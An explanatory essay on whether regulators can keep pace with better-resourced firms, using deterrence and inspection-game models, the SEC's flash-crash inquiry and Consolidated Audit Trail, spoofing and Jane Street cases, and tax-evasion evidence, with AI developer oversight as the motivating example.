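# Can overseers keep pace when the firms they oversee control the frontier technology?

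## What does it mean for an overseer to keep pace?

Oversight means detecting, and sometimes stopping, harmful or unlawful conduct by others. Governments give much of this work to public bodies, which often oversee firms that spend more, move faster and understand the technology better than they do. The US government's centre for testing artificial intelligence (AI) models, known as CAISSI, receives $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). OpenAI, a leading AI developer, spent about $19 billion on research and development in 2025, according to Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026), which draws on figures in the Financial Times. That is roughly $52 million a day, so the centre's annual budget would pay for less than five hours of OpenAI's research and development.

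The comparison exaggerates the difficulty in one respect, since a body that checks a product does not have to build it. Working out how much less it needs is harder and requires a few definitions. An overseer is a body whose job is to detect, and sometimes stop, harmful or unlawful conduct. The overseen are the firms or people it watches. The frontier technology is the most capable technology in a field at a given time, whether or not it has been released. Unreleased technology counts because a firm can use a system internally before anyone outside can examine it.

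Information asymmetry means that the overseen know more than the overseer about what they are doing. A firm knows facts about its own conduct, such as which trades it placed or which test results it discarded, and it usually also has more expertise in the technology. Hiring good engineers narrows the gap in expertise, but the overseer still cannot see the discarded test results unless it has access to the firm's records or someone else reports them.

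Most of the evidence on how overseers cope comes from three long-running cases. Securities regulators police markets in which computers place and cancel orders faster than any person can follow. Tax authorities look for avoidance schemes that skilled advisers keep redesigning, and for software that hides a shop's sales. Antivirus makers try to recognise malicious programs whose authors can test each new version against the same antivirus products before using it. The antivirus case differs from the other two because the overseers are mostly companies, and the people they oversee are criminals who have no duty to cooperate with them.

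Legal scholars such as Gary Marchant describe a related difficulty, the pacing problem, in which technology changes faster than the law that governs it. One cause is that legislators base rules on a fixed picture of the world. In 1958 the US Congress banned any food additive that causes cancer in animals. Later science suggested that at least half of all chemicals might do so at very high doses, but the courts required regulators to follow the law's wording, and Congress did not change it until 1996. The other cause is that legislatures, agencies and courts have become slow. In 2001 a US appeals court ruled on Microsoft's conduct from six years earlier, and the industry had since moved on to other software.

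Speed is probably not the whole explanation. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that the US government has built up a "regulatory debt" by stretching laws written for other purposes and industries instead of passing suitable ones. On their account, some of what looks like slowness is a backlog of decisions that Congress never made. Both explanations concern rules, but up-to-date rules would not be enough, because a regulator with a perfect statute can still fail to see what a firm is doing.

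### Three meanings of keeping pace

People who ask whether an overseer can keep pace may have any of three standards in mind.

The most demanding standard for keeping pace is skill parity, which means that the overseer's staff can do, or at least fully understand, what the firm's engineers do. Comparisons of budgets and salaries suggest this standard, and a small public body will usually fail it.

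Deterrence is a lower standard. It requires the overseer to find enough violations, and the penalties to be heavy enough, that breaking the rules leaves a firm worse off. A ticket inspector can deter fare evasion without knowing how to drive the train.

Timely detection means finding violations before they do serious harm. Timing hardly matters for some offences. A tax authority that uncovers evasion five years late, for example, can still collect the money with interest. Timing matters far more for a series of thefts of nuclear material, an example from *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014). The most valuable theft may be the one that completes a bomb, and discovering the thefts after that achieves very little.

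Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, puts an inspector's aims in a similar order: first to deter illegal activity, then to detect any that still occurs, with as high a probability and as soon as possible. Skill is a means to both aims, and how much of it an overseer needs depends on the penalty, the quality of each check and the time available.

### When checking deters

The economist Gary Becker gave the theory of deterrence its modern form. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. A simple version needs three quantities. Suppose a violation brings a gain of g if it goes unnoticed and a loss of F if the overseer catches it, and let q be the chance of getting caught. The violator then expects (1 − q)g − qF, which falls to zero when

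q = g/(g + F).

Checking deters violations when the chance of getting caught is at least g/(g + F), where g is what a firm gains from a violation that goes uncaught and F is the penalty if it is caught. With g = 10 and F = 40, the threshold is 10/50, or 20%, so a firm gains nothing on average by violating even if the overseer catches only one violation in five.

F is the violator's whole loss, assuming the violator also forfeits the gain. If violators keep the gain and pay a fine of 40, the threshold is the gain divided by the fine, or 25%. An overseer that can take back profits therefore needs to catch fewer violators than one that can only impose fines.

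So far we have assumed that a check always finds a violation, but real checks miss some. If a check finds only a fraction r of violations, the overseer has to check more often to have the same chance of catching one, and the required frequency becomes g/(r(g + F)). Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, set out the same condition in a more general model. The table shows how often the overseer must check when the gain is 10.

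| Share of violations a check finds (r) | Loss if caught: 40 | Loss if caught: 90 | Loss if caught: 190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| 50% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| 20% | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| 10% | cannot deter | 100% | 50% |
| 5% | cannot deter | cannot deter | 100% |

In the first column of results, an overseer whose checks find half of all violations can compensate by checking twice as often. Once that share, r, drops below 20%, even constant checking fails, and adding inspectors of the same quality would not help. The overseer must then either improve its checks or raise the penalty.

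A heavier penalty can make up for a lack of skill over a wide range, but the penalty needed rises steeply as checks find fewer violations. Under constant checking, it has to be at least g(1 − r)/r, where g is the firm's gain from a violation and r is the share of violations that checks find. That is 9 times the gain when checks find 10% of violations and 99 times the gain when they find 1%. When they find none, no penalty is large enough. Penalties are also limited in practice, because a firm cannot pay more than it owns and, as Becker noted, judges or juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very severe. When r is too low for the heaviest penalty a court would really impose to deter violations, the overseer has to raise r through technical skill or better access.

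Governments still have a reason to rely on penalties, because detection costs money. Becker showed that if offenders care only about the average outcome and not about risk, the cheapest policy combines a tiny chance of conviction with an enormous fine. But studies of seven serious crimes across US states, by Smigel and Ehrlich, found that the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect on the number of offences than the severity of the punishment. Becker took this to mean that offenders on balance like risk. Those studies covered crimes such as robbery and burglary in the 1960s, so they are weak evidence about companies. If companies do respond in the same way, raising the detection rate (the share of violations that the overseer finds) would deter more violations than an equal percentage rise in fines.

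The condition leaves out a good deal. Many people and firms comply because they think they should, even when violating would benefit them, and for them the threshold is too strict. Others misjudge their chances of being caught and respond to the detection rate they believe in. Checks also produce false alarms, which burden both sides. The most serious omission, at least for AI, is that deterrence works only on violations that someone chooses. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that Anthropic, another leading AI developer, warned investors that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". A penalty might push such a firm to verify more carefully, but it cannot deter a harm that the firm fails to foresee, and for those harms only timely detection helps.

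### The inspection game

The deterrence condition treats the frequency of checks as fixed, but in practice overseers and firms respond to each other. Game theorists study this as the inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party meets legal obligations it has an incentive to break. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to the analysis of arms control in the 1960s and lists auditing and environmental surveillance among its later uses.

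In the simplest version, neither side can settle on a single choice, so the only equilibrium has both acting at random. If the overseer never checks, the firm violates. If the firm always violates, checking is worthwhile, but then the firm does better to comply and the checks waste money. In the version that Kolokoltsov and colleagues describe, the overseer pays c for each check, collects F from a violator it catches and loses g when a violation goes undetected. The overseer then checks with probability g/(r(g + F)), the frequency in the table above, and the firm violates with probability c/(r(g + F)).

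Suppose a check costs 5, with g = 10 and F = 40 as before. If checks find every violation, the overseer checks 20% of the time and the firm violates 10% of the time. If checks find only half of violations, the overseer has to check twice as often, 40% of the time, and the firm still violates twice as often, 20% of the time.

In many versions of the inspection game, the overseer's reward for catching someone does not depend on the size of the penalty. A well-known result is that the equilibrium crime rate then equals the cost of an inspection divided by that reward, so a heavier penalty leads to fewer inspections and just as much crime. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) tried to defend the commonsense view that heavier penalties reduce crime. It simulated limited numbers of citizens and inspectors who copy more successful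 peers, so that chance eventually eliminates one type of behaviour in each group. High penalties suppressed crime in these simulations, but so did penalties barely larger than the gain from crime, and the risk of crime was greatest at penalties between the two.

The result for very scarce inspectors is more relevant to a tiny overseer. In that case, the outcome depended on how common crime was at the start, and the penalty and the gain no longer mattered. Crime took over when it was initially rare, probably because a small inspectorate that finds little stops looking, and nothing in the model makes it start again. The result comes from a simulation of a crowd whose members imitate one another, with no empirical data, so it may not apply to a handful of large AI developers. Still, it suggests that an overseer's funding should not depend on how many violations it has found lately.

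Overseers can do better by committing in advance. Suppose an overseer has one inspection to use over two periods, and the firm plans a single violation and would pay a penalty equal to its gain. Under von Stengel's formulas, the best plan is to inspect in the first period with probability one third, and otherwise in the second. Even odds would be worse, because a firm that has seen the only inspection happen can violate safely afterwards. If the overseer can bind itself to the random schedule and the firm believes it, the firm obeys the law as long as any inspections remain. The effect ends when the inspections run out, so an overseer with a small annual budget has a reason to keep an inspection in reserve.

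Kolokoltsov and colleagues recount a result by Avenhaus and Kilgour on how one inspector should allocate effort between two firms. If each extra unit of effort on a firm adds more to the chance of detection than the last, the inspector should pick one firm at random and spend all the effort there. If extra effort brings diminishing returns, the inspector should divide it between the firms. Deep technical investigations plausibly fit the first case, because they may find nothing until the investigators understand the system.

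### How a constant lag becomes a wider gap

None of these models includes technical progress. The value of r stays constant in all of them, whereas an overseer of a fast-moving technology has to work to keep r from falling.

In a second simple model, the capability of the frontier technology doubles every d months, and the overseer's tools and understanding are L months behind. The frontier is then ahead by a factor of 2^(L/d).

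| Capability doubles every | Overseer 3 months behind | Overseer 6 months behind | Overseer 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 4 months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 2 months | 2.8 | 8 | 64 |

If an overseer stays exactly six months behind, the gap still grows from a factor of 1.7 to a factor of 8 as the doubling time falls from eight months to two. Each halving of the doubling time squares the gap, so to hold it at 1.7 the overseer would have to halve its lag each time, first to three months and then to six weeks. This is a current concern in AI. Kornbluh reports that the evaluation group METR found Anthropic's models improving at about twice their earlier pace.

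The right remedy for the lag depends on its cause. If the lag comes from delays in hiring or buying computers, more money will shorten it. If the overseer sees each system only on the day of its release, a legal right to earlier access could cut the lag by months, even if the overseer's staff became no more skilled.

Faster progress also makes timely detection harder. Detection lag is the time between when a violation occurs, or a new technique appears, and when the overseer recognizes it. If the lag is six months and the technology doubles every eight months, the overseer reaches its finding before the technology has doubled once. If the technology doubles every two months, it has doubled three times by then, and the finding may concern a system that the firm has already replaced. Whether this matters depends on how long the harm takes to arrive, which the model does not cover.

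It also leaves out that capability is not a single quantity, so an overseer may be far behind in one area and level in another. Progress does not come in steady doublings, and overseers can sometimes shorten the lag by using the frontier technology themselves, without having to reinvent it. Most importantly, an eightfold gap in capability does not mean that checks find an eighth of violations. Some checks stay easy however advanced the thing they check. For example, an auditor can confirm a bank balance by asking the bank, without knowing how the client made the money. Other checks fail as soon as the overseen firm learns a trick that the overseer has not seen. Whether a lagging overseer can still deter violations depends on how fast r falls as the gap widens. Neither model gives that rate, so it has to come from the record of particular overseers.

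## How do securities regulators watch markets faster than themselves?

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour, and regulators took nearly five months to explain why. Gregg Berman, an adviser at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the US stock market, described the inquiry in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010). At about 2:40 p.m., the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index, fell 5% in five minutes. While it recovered over the next ten minutes, hundreds of shares and funds fell to a penny or less before rebounding.

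The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the SEC divided the work. The CFTC took the E-Mini, which trades on a single market, and had all the relevant data within a few weeks. The SEC took shares, which trade on many exchanges, each with its own formats, conventions and databases. A dedicated SEC team spent three months on this problem alone and didn't have everything in one database until mid-August. The comparison is a little unfair, because the SEC had thousands of shares to examine and the CFTC had one contract. Still, Berman attributed the delay to the incompatible records, not to a lack of skill.

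Even the finished database did not show who had sent each order or what route it had taken. People in the industry also warned the SEC that nobody could reconstruct trading to the millisecond, so its staff mostly worked minute by minute. That was enough to establish that the E-Mini plunged before the crisis in shares. Standing orders to buy the E-Mini had dwindled from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to about 1,000 when the price plunged, while one large trader had set a program to sell 75,000 contracts without any limit on price or time.

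Teams of 20 or more SEC staff interviewed trading firms and exchanges, up to three or four times a day, to learn what they could not learn from the data. The staff expected to hear about exchange rules and faulty routing. Instead, traders said they had stopped trading because prices were moving so fast that they no longer trusted their own data. The SEC was slower than these firms and knew less about trading, but it could make them explain what they had done, and the firms had not understood the market that afternoon either.

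### From MIDAS to the Consolidated Audit Trail

The SEC began by hiring Tradeworx, a high-frequency trading firm, in 2012 to supply a system called MIDAS (Market Information Data Analytics System), which started work in January 2013. Press reports put the price at about $2.5 million for the first year. MIDAS gathered roughly a billion records a day, timestamped to the microsecond, from the data feeds that exchanges sell to traders. Within three years of the crash, the SEC could see roughly what a well-equipped trading firm sees. But because the feeds do not identify traders, MIDAS could show that someone had placed and cancelled a thousand orders but not who, which made it much more useful for studying the market than for catching anyone.

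The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) fills that gap by linking every order in US shares and options to the account behind it. Berman said that with such a system the SEC could have explained the crash a few months earlier. The SEC proposed the CAT in late May 2010, adopted the rule in July 2012 and approved a detailed plan in November 2016. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the exchanges declared it fully implemented in July 2024, 14 years after the crash, although brokers began reporting in stages from 2020. The rule had left competing exchanges to build the system together. Their first contractor, Thesys, an offshoot of Tradeworx, missed its deadlines and lost the job in 2019.

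Suppose a customer asks a broker to buy 1,000 shares. The broker records the time, the terms and a code for the customer, then sends 600 shares of the order to an exchange and 400 to a second broker, which sends its part to another exchange. Each firm reports its step to the central database, along with the identifier it used when passing the order on. The database matches each firm's "sent" record with the next firm's "received" record until it reaches the trades, then assigns a single identifier to the whole chain. According to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026), the plan called for a provisional chain by noon on the day after the trade and a corrected one at 8 a.m. on the fifth day, but an exemption later moved the noon deadline to 9 p.m.

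Securities regulators study trading records several days after the trades instead of watching in real time, and rely on automatic trading halts to stop a sudden collapse. The delay hardly weakens deterrence, because regulators can still trace the trader and usually the money.

Trading records are also less precise than the trading itself. An SEC proposal of November 2026 would require most firms to keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). The fastest firms react in well under a tenth of a millisecond, so one could act hundreds of times within that margin. An exchange's own clock settles the order of events on that exchange, but the order of some events across firms will remain uncertain however much data regulators hold.

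### From a record to a case

Self-regulatory organisations do much of the daily watching. These are private bodies that US law requires to police their own members, and they include every exchange and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a non-profit that brokers fund, and it also watches trading for exchanges under contract. A FINRA subsidiary took over the CAT from Thesys.

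The SEC supervises these organisations, and at times it has had to force them to monitor their members. FINRA's predecessor built its audit trail for Nasdaq shares because a 1996 settlement with the SEC required one, after the SEC accused it of failing to police its dealers. A settlement in 2000 required a group of options exchanges to build one too. Industry bodies provided staff and expertise that the SEC could not have afforded, but the SEC could not simply trust them to find out what their members were doing.

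Surveillance software searches the linked records and flags suspicious patterns, such as an account that places large orders on one side of the market, trades on the other and then cancels the large orders. An analyst checks whether the flagged trading has an innocent explanation, asks the broker about it and, if suspicion remains, finds out who the customer is. FINRA can discipline brokers itself but has no power over hedge funds or private traders, so it refers those cases to the SEC, which can sue. Only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges.

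The SEC also runs its own searches for suspicious trading. Insider trading inquiries traditionally began with a share whose price had jumped on an announcement, and investigators then asked who had bought it beforehand. The SEC's Market Abuse Unit, set up in 2010, often starts with traders instead and looks for people whose trades across many shares are too successful to be luck. This method requires the regulator to recognise the same trader at different brokers, a requirement that later became important in the argument over what the CAT should record.

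### What the record costs

In 2016 the SEC expected the CAT to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The exchanges' initial budget for 2025 was over $248 million, and Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, said the cost had "ballooned beyond belief". But the volume of data grew even faster. The 2016 plan assumed 58 billion records a day, or about 14.6 trillion a year, and the system took in 154 trillion events in 2024. Dividing cost by volume gives these rough unit costs:

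| Budget | Annual cost | Annual volume | Cost per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 estimate | $55.8 million | 14.6 trillion records (planned) | $3.82 |
| 2025, as first approved | $248 million | 154 trillion events (2024) | $1.61 |
| 2025, as revised that November | $188 million | 154 trillion events (2024) | $1.22 |
| 2026 | $156 million | 154 trillion events (2024) | $1.01 |

These figures are only roughly comparable. The last three rows compare a later year's budget with the volume for 2024, and the planned "records" may not be the same unit as the "events" the operators now count. Cloud computing fees are easier to compare because the operators gave fees and events for the same years. The fees fell from $1.25 per million events in 2022 to $1.10 in 2023 and $0.88 in 2024. Total cost reached 4.4 times the estimate while volume reached 10.5 times the plan, so the main error was in the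 volume forecast.

That error was probably hard to avoid. According to the SEC, the median daily number of quotes in listed options rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025, doubling about every 20 months. Sending a quote costs a trading firm almost nothing, but an overseer that records every quote has to pay to process and store it, so its costs depend on how many quotes the firms send.

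The SEC has responded by collecting and processing less. In December 2024 it let the operators keep older files in cheaper storage and stop linking quotes from options market makers, the firms that continuously offer to buy and sell options. These changes should save about $30 million in their first year. An exemption in September 2025 relaxed the rules on next-day linkage, late records, data retention and an online search tool. In March 2026 the SEC amended and approved a further package that made much of this permanent. The operators had estimated that the package would save $55 million to $73 million a year. They now need to produce the provisional next-day chain only when the SEC asks.

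The SEC ended the collection of personal data in stages. It dropped social security numbers, full birth dates and account numbers in 2020, and Americans' names, addresses and birth years in February 2025. In January 2026 it made both changes permanent, extended them to foreigners and companies, and provided for the deletion of details already collected. The operators expected this to save only $7 million to $9 million a year, so privacy must have been the main reason.

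The industry fought over who should pay for the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's 2023 funding model, mainly because the agency had not justified letting exchanges pass their costs on to brokers, according to *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. A temporary model now splits the CAT costs assigned to each trade equally among the exchange or other self-regulatory body, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. In Texas, a class action, *Davidson v. Atkins*, challenged the SEC's authority to require the system at all.

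On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal the 2012 rule, run the CAT itself and pay for it with money from Congress (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). Brokers and exchanges would keep reporting substantially the same data. Comments are due by 25 January 2027. Legis1 lists FINRA, Nasdaq and the trading firm Citadel among those that had backed public funding. In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA, a trade body for securities firms, blames the present arrangement for insular decisions and large cost overruns.

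Public control would make one body responsible for both the CAT's data and its costs. The CAT would also have to compete for funding with everything else the SEC does. Its 2026 budget of $156 million equals about 7% of the roughly $2.1 billion the SEC spends in a year. In August, Atkins said the agency would assess whether it had the resources to take on the system (Roland, 2026, *US SEC’s Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says*).

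The privacy case for the cuts is serious. A database of every investor's trades is an obvious target for hackers, who broke into the SEC's company filing system in 2016. Randall mentions a more recent lapse in the SEC's handling of sensitive data. The American Securities Association, a group of smaller financial firms, called the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" and objected that the government was watching people's trades without a warrant.

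The case against the cuts is that they weaken the CAT soon after its completion. Without names in the CAT, regulators must get them from brokers through "electronic blue sheets", a request system from the late 1980s. This takes time, but the delay seems tolerable because an investigator needs a name only after finding something suspicious. The customer code is much harder to replace. It lets regulators see that accounts at two brokers belong to the same person, even when they do not know who that person is. The operators have asked for comments on abolishing the code as well. If the SEC agreed, regulators would lose much of the basis for their search for traders with improbable success, whereas removing the names only slows that search.

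### Does seeing more mean catching more?

The SEC now sees far more than it did in 2010. Whether it catches a larger share of violations is difficult to say, because nobody can count the violations that went unnoticed. Economists have tried to estimate them with a method called detection-controlled estimation. It starts from the fact that the share of events that end in prosecution is the product of two unknowns:

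share prosecuted = share with a violation × chance that a violation leads to prosecution.

If 3% of takeovers led to a prosecution for insider trading, for instance, there might have been violations in 3% of takeovers, all of them caught, or in 20%, with 15% of those caught. To tell these apart, researchers look for factors that affect only the violation rate or only the detection rate. The profit on offer should affect the temptation to cheat, for example, while conspicuous trading should affect the chance of getting caught. The estimate depends heavily on sorting these factors correctly, and there is no true count of violations to check it against.

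Vinay Patel and Tālis Putniņš applied the method to US prosecutions in *How Much Insider Trading Happens in Stock Markets?*, a working paper that first circulated around 2020. They estimated that insider trading occurs in about one in five mergers and acquisitions and one in 20 quarterly earnings announcements. Authorities detect and prosecute only about 15% of it.

*Stock Price Manipulation* (Comerton-Forde and Putniņš, 2014) examines a different offence, trading just before the market closes to move the closing price. Funds use closing prices to value their holdings, so a small change can be worth a lot of money. The paper estimates that about 1% of closing prices in its US and Canadian sample were manipulated, and that roughly 300 instances went unprosecuted for each one prosecuted. The detection rate would then be about 0.3%, some 50 times lower than for insider trading. One reason may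 be that insider trading leaves a profitable trade just before a public announcement, so investigators know where to look, whereas a few trades at the end of the day look much like ordinary business.

In the US, an insider trader can have to hand back the profit and pay a civil penalty of up to three times as much. At that maximum, the loss F is three times the gain g, so the threshold g/(g + F) in the previous section's deterrence condition is 25%. With a detection rate of only 15%, fines alone would not deter someone who cared only about the average outcome, and the threat of prison or a ruined career would have to provide the remaining deterrence. For manipulation of closing prices, the penalty would need to be about 300 times the gain.

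These rates apply to single violations, and people who get away with one often try again. If each insider trade had an independent 15% chance of being detected, someone who made ten would have an 80% chance of being caught at least once. Searching by trader should raise the odds further, since each additional well-timed trade makes the pattern clearer.

Two SEC cases show that better data can expose hidden schemes, but they are weak evidence that it exposes them early. In 2015 the SEC charged 32 defendants over a scheme in which hackers stole company press releases before publication and traders made more than $100 million from them. The SEC credited its analysis of trading patterns. In December 2022 it accused Lawrence Billimek, a trader at a large asset manager, of tipping off an associate about his employer's coming orders, a scheme it valued at $47 million. Investigators uncovered it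 using data from the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). Searching one share at a time would probably have missed both schemes. The first had run for about five years, and the second since at least 2016.

*Exchange trading rules, surveillance and suspected insider trading* (Aitken, Cumming and Zhan, 2015) provides broader evidence from 22 stock exchanges between 2003 and 2011. It identified suspected cases from unusual trading before news, so it did not rely on what prosecutors happened to find. Exchanges with more detailed rules and surveillance had fewer suspected cases, but the profit per case was higher. Perhaps surveillance discourages small offenders and leaves the large or careful ones. There is no similar comparison for the CAT, and both estimates of undetected abuse use data from before it was completed.

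### When the data were there all along

The regulators investigating the flash crash missed a violation that was in their own data. Navinder Sarao traded E-Mini futures from his parents' house in west London. He used modified software to place large sell orders slightly above the market price and to keep moving them so that nobody would accept them. The orders made it look as if heavy selling was coming, which pushed the price down, and Sarao profited before cancelling them. He used this tactic, known as spoofing, on many days, including 6 May 2010, the day of the crash.

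All these orders were on the one market whose full order book the CFTC had assembled within weeks, but the regulators' joint report in September 2010 did not mention spoofing. The regulators were asking why buyers had disappeared, and they had found a large seller who seemed to explain it. The exchange had already questioned Sarao about his cancelled orders. The key lead came in 2012, when an outside trader who had been studying data from that day reported the pattern to the CFTC. US authorities charged Sarao in April 2015, almost five years after the crash, and he pleaded guilty the following year. Economists still disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash.

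The CFTC had good access but could not recognise spoofing, so the share of violations its check would find (r in the model) was close to zero. That share rose once investigators knew the pattern. The CFTC set up a spoofing task force in 2018, and in 2020 JPMorgan paid $920 million to settle charges over spoofing that went back to 2008, in trades whose records exchanges had held for years.

A more recent case, in India, is still unresolved. Indian exchanges attach a client code to every order, so the market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), could already see who was trading. But SEBI's inquiry into Jane Street, a New York trading firm, began with press reports about a US lawsuit. Jane Street had sued a rival, Millennium, in April 2024 for allegedly taking a secret trading strategy, and the court proceedings revealed that the strategy involved Indian options and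 had made about $1 billion in a year.

In an interim order on 3 July 2025, SEBI alleged that on certain days Jane Street bought large amounts of bank shares and futures in the morning, which raised the Bank Nifty index, while building a much larger options position that would gain if the index fell. Later in the day the firm sold the shares and futures, and the index dropped. On 17 January 2024, by SEBI's account, Jane Street lost about 62 crore rupees (a crore is ten million) on the shares and futures and made about 735 crore on the options. SEBI put the unlawful gains at about 4,843 crore rupees, then worth roughly $570 million, and barred the firm from trading in India. It lifted the ban after Jane Street deposited that sum in escrow, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026).

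Jane Street denies manipulating the market (Deccan Chronicle, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*, 2026). It has told India's Securities Appellate Tribunal that surveillance reports by SEBI and the National Stock Exchange found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, 2026). If that description of the reports is accurate, either the trading was legitimate or the surveillance was not designed to recognise a strategy spread across shares, futures and options. The tribunal has not decided which.

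The argument before the tribunal has so far been about data. Jane Street wants order logs with timestamps, prices, quantities and the other parties to its trades. SEBI says it has handed over everything it relied on, and VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data* (2026) reports SEBI's complaint that the firm is trying to delay the investigation. On 21 October 2026 the tribunal reserved its decision on the records, Business Standard reported. More than 15 months after the interim order, SEBI still described the matter as under investigation. Detailed records also give the accused more to request, and a firm with good lawyers can make a case last longer after detection than it took to detect the conduct.

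SEBI has at least kept looking for the pattern. In September 2026 it acted against two related firms that it accused of using futures trades to distort the prices of smaller, thinly traded shares and profit on options, according to The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026).

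## How do tax authorities keep up with avoidance schemes and sales-hiding software?

Securities regulators can make exchanges record every order, but tax authorities have no comparable record of what a plumber earned or a restaurant sold. For much of the economy, they start from what taxpayers choose to declare. Some taxpayers exploit this through evasion and others through avoidance, which call for different responses.

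Tax evasion is illegal and involves hiding or misstating facts, for example by leaving cash sales out of the accounts. Avoidance means using the wording of tax law to gain an advantage the legislature never intended, often through artificial transactions.

An authority can catch evasion if someone other than the taxpayer supplies the facts. An avoider may have declared every transaction accurately, so the dispute is about what the law means. The authority has to learn of the scheme early, then defeat it in court or get the law changed. The distinction between evasion and avoidance can be unclear, because courts reject many avoidance schemes, which means the tax was due all along. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, won 86% of its avoidance cases in court in 2011–12, according to the National Audit Office's *Tax avoidance* (2012).

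### Why people rarely cheat on their wages

The best evidence on evasion comes from Denmark. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The Danish tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the other half. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. Some letters said an audit was certain, and others put the chance at 50%.

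Auditors found that people had failed to declare about 42% of the income that no one else reported, but only about 0.3% of the income that an employer, bank or other third party reported. Third parties reported roughly 95% of all income, so overall evasion was only a little over 2%. The earlier audits and the letters both led people to declare more of the income that no third party reported, but had no effect on third-party reported income, where there was almost nothing left to correct.

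Third-party reporting requires someone other than the taxpayer to report facts to the tax authority. An employer reports what it paid each worker, and a computer compares this with the worker's return and flags any shortfall. Suppose that evading 100 in tax carries a fine of 100 on top of the tax itself. The chance of detection must then exceed 50%, the threshold g/(g + F) in the deterrence condition. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, audits well under 1% of individual returns, so audits alone would fall far short of that threshold. Matching employers' reports to returns brings the chance of detection close to 100% for wages, at very little cost per return.

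US estimates show a similar pattern. The table uses figures from the IRS's *Tax Gap Estimates for Tax Years 2014–2016* (2022).

| Visibility of the income | Share misreported |
|---|---|
| Employer reports it and withholds tax (wages) | 1% |
| Third parties report it but withhold nothing (such as interest and dividends) | 6% |
| Little or no third-party reporting (such as sole traders' income) | 55% |

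The 55% and Denmark's 42% are not quite comparable. The IRS uses detection-controlled estimation, the method economists applied to insider trading, to scale up its audit results for what auditors miss. The Danish figure counts only what auditors found, so the true rate in Denmark was probably higher.

Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* reports that the latest US estimates, for 2022, still put the accuracy of wage reporting at 99% and misreporting of the least visible income at about 55%. The gross tax gap, the tax people owed but did not pay voluntarily and on time, was $696 billion, or 15% of what they owed. These figures are projections from audits of returns for 2014 to 2016, so they are weak evidence of whether behaviour has changed since. The IRS should have published an update in autumn 2025, but the 2022 estimate was still the latest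 in mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*.

Kleven and colleagues compared possible predictors of evasion to test whether employees evade less tax than self-employed people because third parties report their income or because they are more honest. The share of a person's income that was self-reported predicted evasion far better than social characteristics such as age and sex. The results mostly suggest that Danes are unable to cheat rather than unwilling.

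Employers usually report honestly because they have little to gain from lying. They need accurate payroll records to run the business, they deduct wages from their own taxable profit, and at a large firm many people would have to keep quiet about a false report. These incentives are weaker in a family business that pays cash. In the UK, where most employees have tax deducted from their pay, small businesses accounted for 62% of the tax gap in 2024–25 and ordinary individuals for 4%, according to HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2026).

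Matching also fails when taxpayers can adjust a figure that nobody else reports. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) studied firms in Ecuador whose declared revenue was lower than third-party reports implied. When the tax authority told them about the discrepancy, many raised their declared revenue. But they also raised their declared costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue, so the authority collected almost no extra tax.

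### Making promoters disclose their schemes

Third-party reports are little help against a scheme that depends on a clever reading of the law. A UK taxpayer who entered such a scheme in April 2023 did not have to file a return covering it until the end of January 2025. If HMRC first learns of the scheme from a return filed at that deadline, almost 22 months have passed, and the promoter may have sold it to thousands of people.

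The UK introduced the Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes (DOTAS) regime in 2004 to shorten that lag. It requires the promoter, the person who designs or markets a scheme, to explain it to HMRC within five days of making it available. The duty passes to the user if a foreign promoter has not disclosed, if legal privilege prevents a lawyer from doing so, or if a company devised the scheme in-house. HMRC's *Disclosure of tax avoidance schemes* gives three tests for whether someone has to disclose an arrangement:

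- The arrangement should be expected to provide a tax advantage.
- That advantage is one of the main benefits expected.
- The arrangement fits at least one "hallmark", a description set out in law.

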